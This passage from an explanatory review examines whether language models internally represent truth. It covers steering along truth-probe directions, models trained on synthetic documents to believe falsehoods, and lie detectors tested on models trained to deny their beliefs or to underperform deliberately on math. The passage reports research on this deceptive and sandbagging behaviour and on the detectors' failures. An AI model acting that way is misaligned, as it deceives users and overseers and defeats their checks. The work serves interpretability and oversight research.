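| True | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |
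| False | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) |

The direction (1, −1) scores both true states 1 and both false states −1, because the unrelated feature cancels out. Logistic regression finds this direction. The mass-mean probe subtracts the average false state, (−1, 0), from the average true state, (1, 0), and gets (2, 0). Along that direction, one true state and one false state have the same score, so the mass-mean probe classifies the states less accurately than logistic regression.

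The difference between the average true and false states, (2, 0), is a better direction for interventions than the probe's direction, (1, −1). Adding (2, 0) to the average false state gives exactly the average true state. Moving the average false state along (1, −1) until the probe's score rises from −1 to 1 gives (0, −1) instead. The probe gives this point the same score as the average true state, but the shift has also changed the unrelated feature, which may affect the rest of the model.

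In the 70B model, the mass-mean direction had no such general advantage. When the probes were trained on statements about cities, with or without negations, the mass-mean direction had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction on false statements but a smaller effect on true ones. Overlap between features may therefore matter less in this model, at least for these statements.

### What else could have this effect

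The last two rows of the table, from the probes for probable text described earlier, are a reason to be cautious about treating these effects as evidence that a model represents truth. Those probes classify statements poorly when true ones tend to be improbable, yet the mass-mean version had an effect of about 0.7 on false statements in both models. Among affirmative translations, the true statements are usually also the probable ones, so pushing a statement toward "probable" could easily have the same effect as pushing it toward "true".

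Negated translations would show whether an intervention pushes the model toward "true" or toward "these two words belong together". The first should make the model answer TRUE whether or not the statement contains "not", while the second should make it answer FALSE when "does not mean" joins the two words. Marks and Tegmark report effects only for affirmative translations. They also say that they can't use their statements to distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

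A direction that seems to represent truth could just make the model favor the word TRUE. Because the prompt starts with labeled examples, the model can predict that a label will follow the statement, and it could prepare its answer at the end of the statement. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a supposed factuality direction that, in simple contexts, pushes a model to answer "yes" to every question. On one set of questions about chakras, steering along this direction had one effect with an empty context and the opposite effect after a full conversation.

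A better test would look at decisions the model makes without labeling the statement true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, the model is using that representation as a believer would.

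*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering identifies a way to control a model but doesn't show that the model represents the concept. Showing that would also require evidence that the steering direction works on other kinds of data, affects little else, and combines properly with the model's other computations. For truth, this last requirement would make consistency a causal test. Pushing A toward "false" should lower the score of "A and B", raise the score of "not A", and leave the scores of unrelated statements unchanged.

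Steering also doesn't show that a model needs the direction. To test this, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of answer correctness, also erases the direction and, in a separate intervention, swaps parts of the hidden states between correct and incorrect examples. It concludes that the direction is necessary and that the causal effect fits within five dimensions, which could still include more than one direction.

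In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, directions specific to one type of truth steered the model's behavior much better than the general direction did. The direction that works best for monitoring truthfulness across many subjects may therefore not be the one that most affects the model's answers in any one subject.

### Models trained to believe falsehoods

To test for misrepresentation, researchers need a model with a known false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to produce such models in *Believe It or Not* (2025). For each falsehood, such as the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text. For comparison, they gave an unmodified model a persuasive prompt asserting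 the same falsehood.

Both methods affected more than direct answers: the models used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and it influenced their estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. When told to reason from first principles, or when another model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted models often dropped it, while the trained models mostly did not. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later trained models to accept whatever facts a prompt supplies. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the models still dropped these beliefs under push-back more easily than beliefs instilled by training on documents about one fact.

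Slocum and colleagues then trained truth probes on general knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted claims. Except on the most blatant falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Probes trained on correct labels thus reproduced the model's errors, as Harding's third condition requires.

Probes also gave the claim high scores in the prompted models, even though those models often abandoned it when challenged. A high probe score therefore doesn't show how firmly a model holds a belief. It may reflect what the model treats as true in the current context.

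The experiment also doesn't rule out that the probe detects what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Thousands of documents that take a claim for granted make it look widely accepted as well as true, so the output of a probe for common belief should change too. Documents that describe a popular belief and explain why it is mistaken would separate the two properties.

Researchers ran a stricter test of whether any linear probe could still tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts it had not been trained on, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics at a time. The probes identified most of the falsehoods when tested on the topic left out each time. They missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events.

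Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. One of these probes responded partly to how "normal" a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

### Models that deny what they believe

What a model believes can also differ from what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) follow a common definition and count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might only have learned to repeat the sentence. They examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

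They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. One type believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on math questions asked in English. Some of the hidden beliefs are true, such as a model's belief that it invents citations, but the models' denials are false.

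The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is female should use the feminine *allée* when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained gender in 78% of such cases, and the math models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new math questions.

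For comparison, Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia questions they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tested did better on more capable models. The table shows median results for three of the detectors, first on prompted lying and then on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

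| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the response itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs fell less sharply. The probe on the response still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four, although its yes-or-no classifications were close to chance. Part of the failure therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses.

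Training is also not the only cause of the poor results, since the probe on the response and the log-probability detector did badly even when an unmodified model followed a prompt to keep the user's gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so its later drop probably comes from the training.

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained models. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Such selection is hard to avoid, because a test case can be verified only if some method can detect that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

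These results are evidence against using current probes as lie detectors, but weaker evidence about whether the models represent truth. The probes were trained to separate honest from deceptive responses, and a model could represent "the user is female" as true yet deny it without producing the activation pattern that the probe detects.

### Disagreement without lying

Probes and answers also disagree in models that nobody trained to deceive. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared how confident the probe and the answer were, and found more ordinary explanations for the disagreement than the one some researchers had inferred, that models say things they know to be false.

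Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 and the probe gives it 0.55. The probe is scored as correct, but it was nearly guessing. Liu and colleagues call this confabulation, since the model's answer is confident while the probe's reading of its hidden states is uncertain. They use "heterogeneity" for cases where the probe and the answers are each reliable on different questions. They reserve "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, and keep the quotation marks because they make no claim about intent.

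They tested two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. These are GPT-J's accuracies, with a combination that takes a weighted average of the two probabilities:

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Factual claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

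On the first two datasets, confident contradictions were rare. Averaging the probe's predictions with the model's answers improved results on science questions, which supports heterogeneity, because averaging could hardly help if the probe already contained all the information in the answers. Only the factual claims produced many cases of "deception". On those claims, the probe also made many confident errors, and the model's own answers were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each dataset and suspect that a better prompt would have changed this result in particular.

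The probe had also learned from labeled examples, while the model had not. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on factual claims, but trailed it by 1.7 on the yes/no questions. Some of a probe's lead may come from training on the task rather than from knowledge missing from the model's answers. These models are far behind current ones, so the proportions may not carry over to newer models, but the distinctions apply to any comparison between a probe and a model's answers.

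### Belief without an internal representation of truth

All of this assumes that a model with beliefs has something inside it that marks sentences as true or false, which many accounts of belief do not require. People explained each other's behavior by beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. Decision theorists derive a person's beliefs and desires from preferences between options, and philosophers in the tradition of Donald Davidson attribute beliefs by making the best overall sense of what someone says and does. On these accounts, a model that consistently plans, calculates and argues as if cakes bake at 450°F believes that they do, regardless of what a probe finds.

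Herrmann and Levinstein accept that belief in general needs no internal representation of truth, and that uniformity goes against the spirit of accounts of belief that don't require one. They reply that the evidence available for language models differs from the evidence available for people. It isn't clear that language models have preferences, and their behavior is almost entirely text, but their hidden states can be fully inspected and altered. With people, we can observe preferences and many kinds of behavior, but we have much less access to internal states.

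This reply's point about limited behavior has become weaker. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein could say that models do no long-term planning, but Slocum and colleagues were already testing beliefs through tasks that involved using tools. The reply also doesn't require a truth direction for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth in different ways for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but a single probe could not read them.

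Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They say it confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and a model trained only to predict text may do better by keeping track of what is true. Whether models do this is an empirical question, since accurate beliefs aren't useful in every situation.

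Evidence from behavior can also be ambiguous. One of Slocum and colleagues' models had learned the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.
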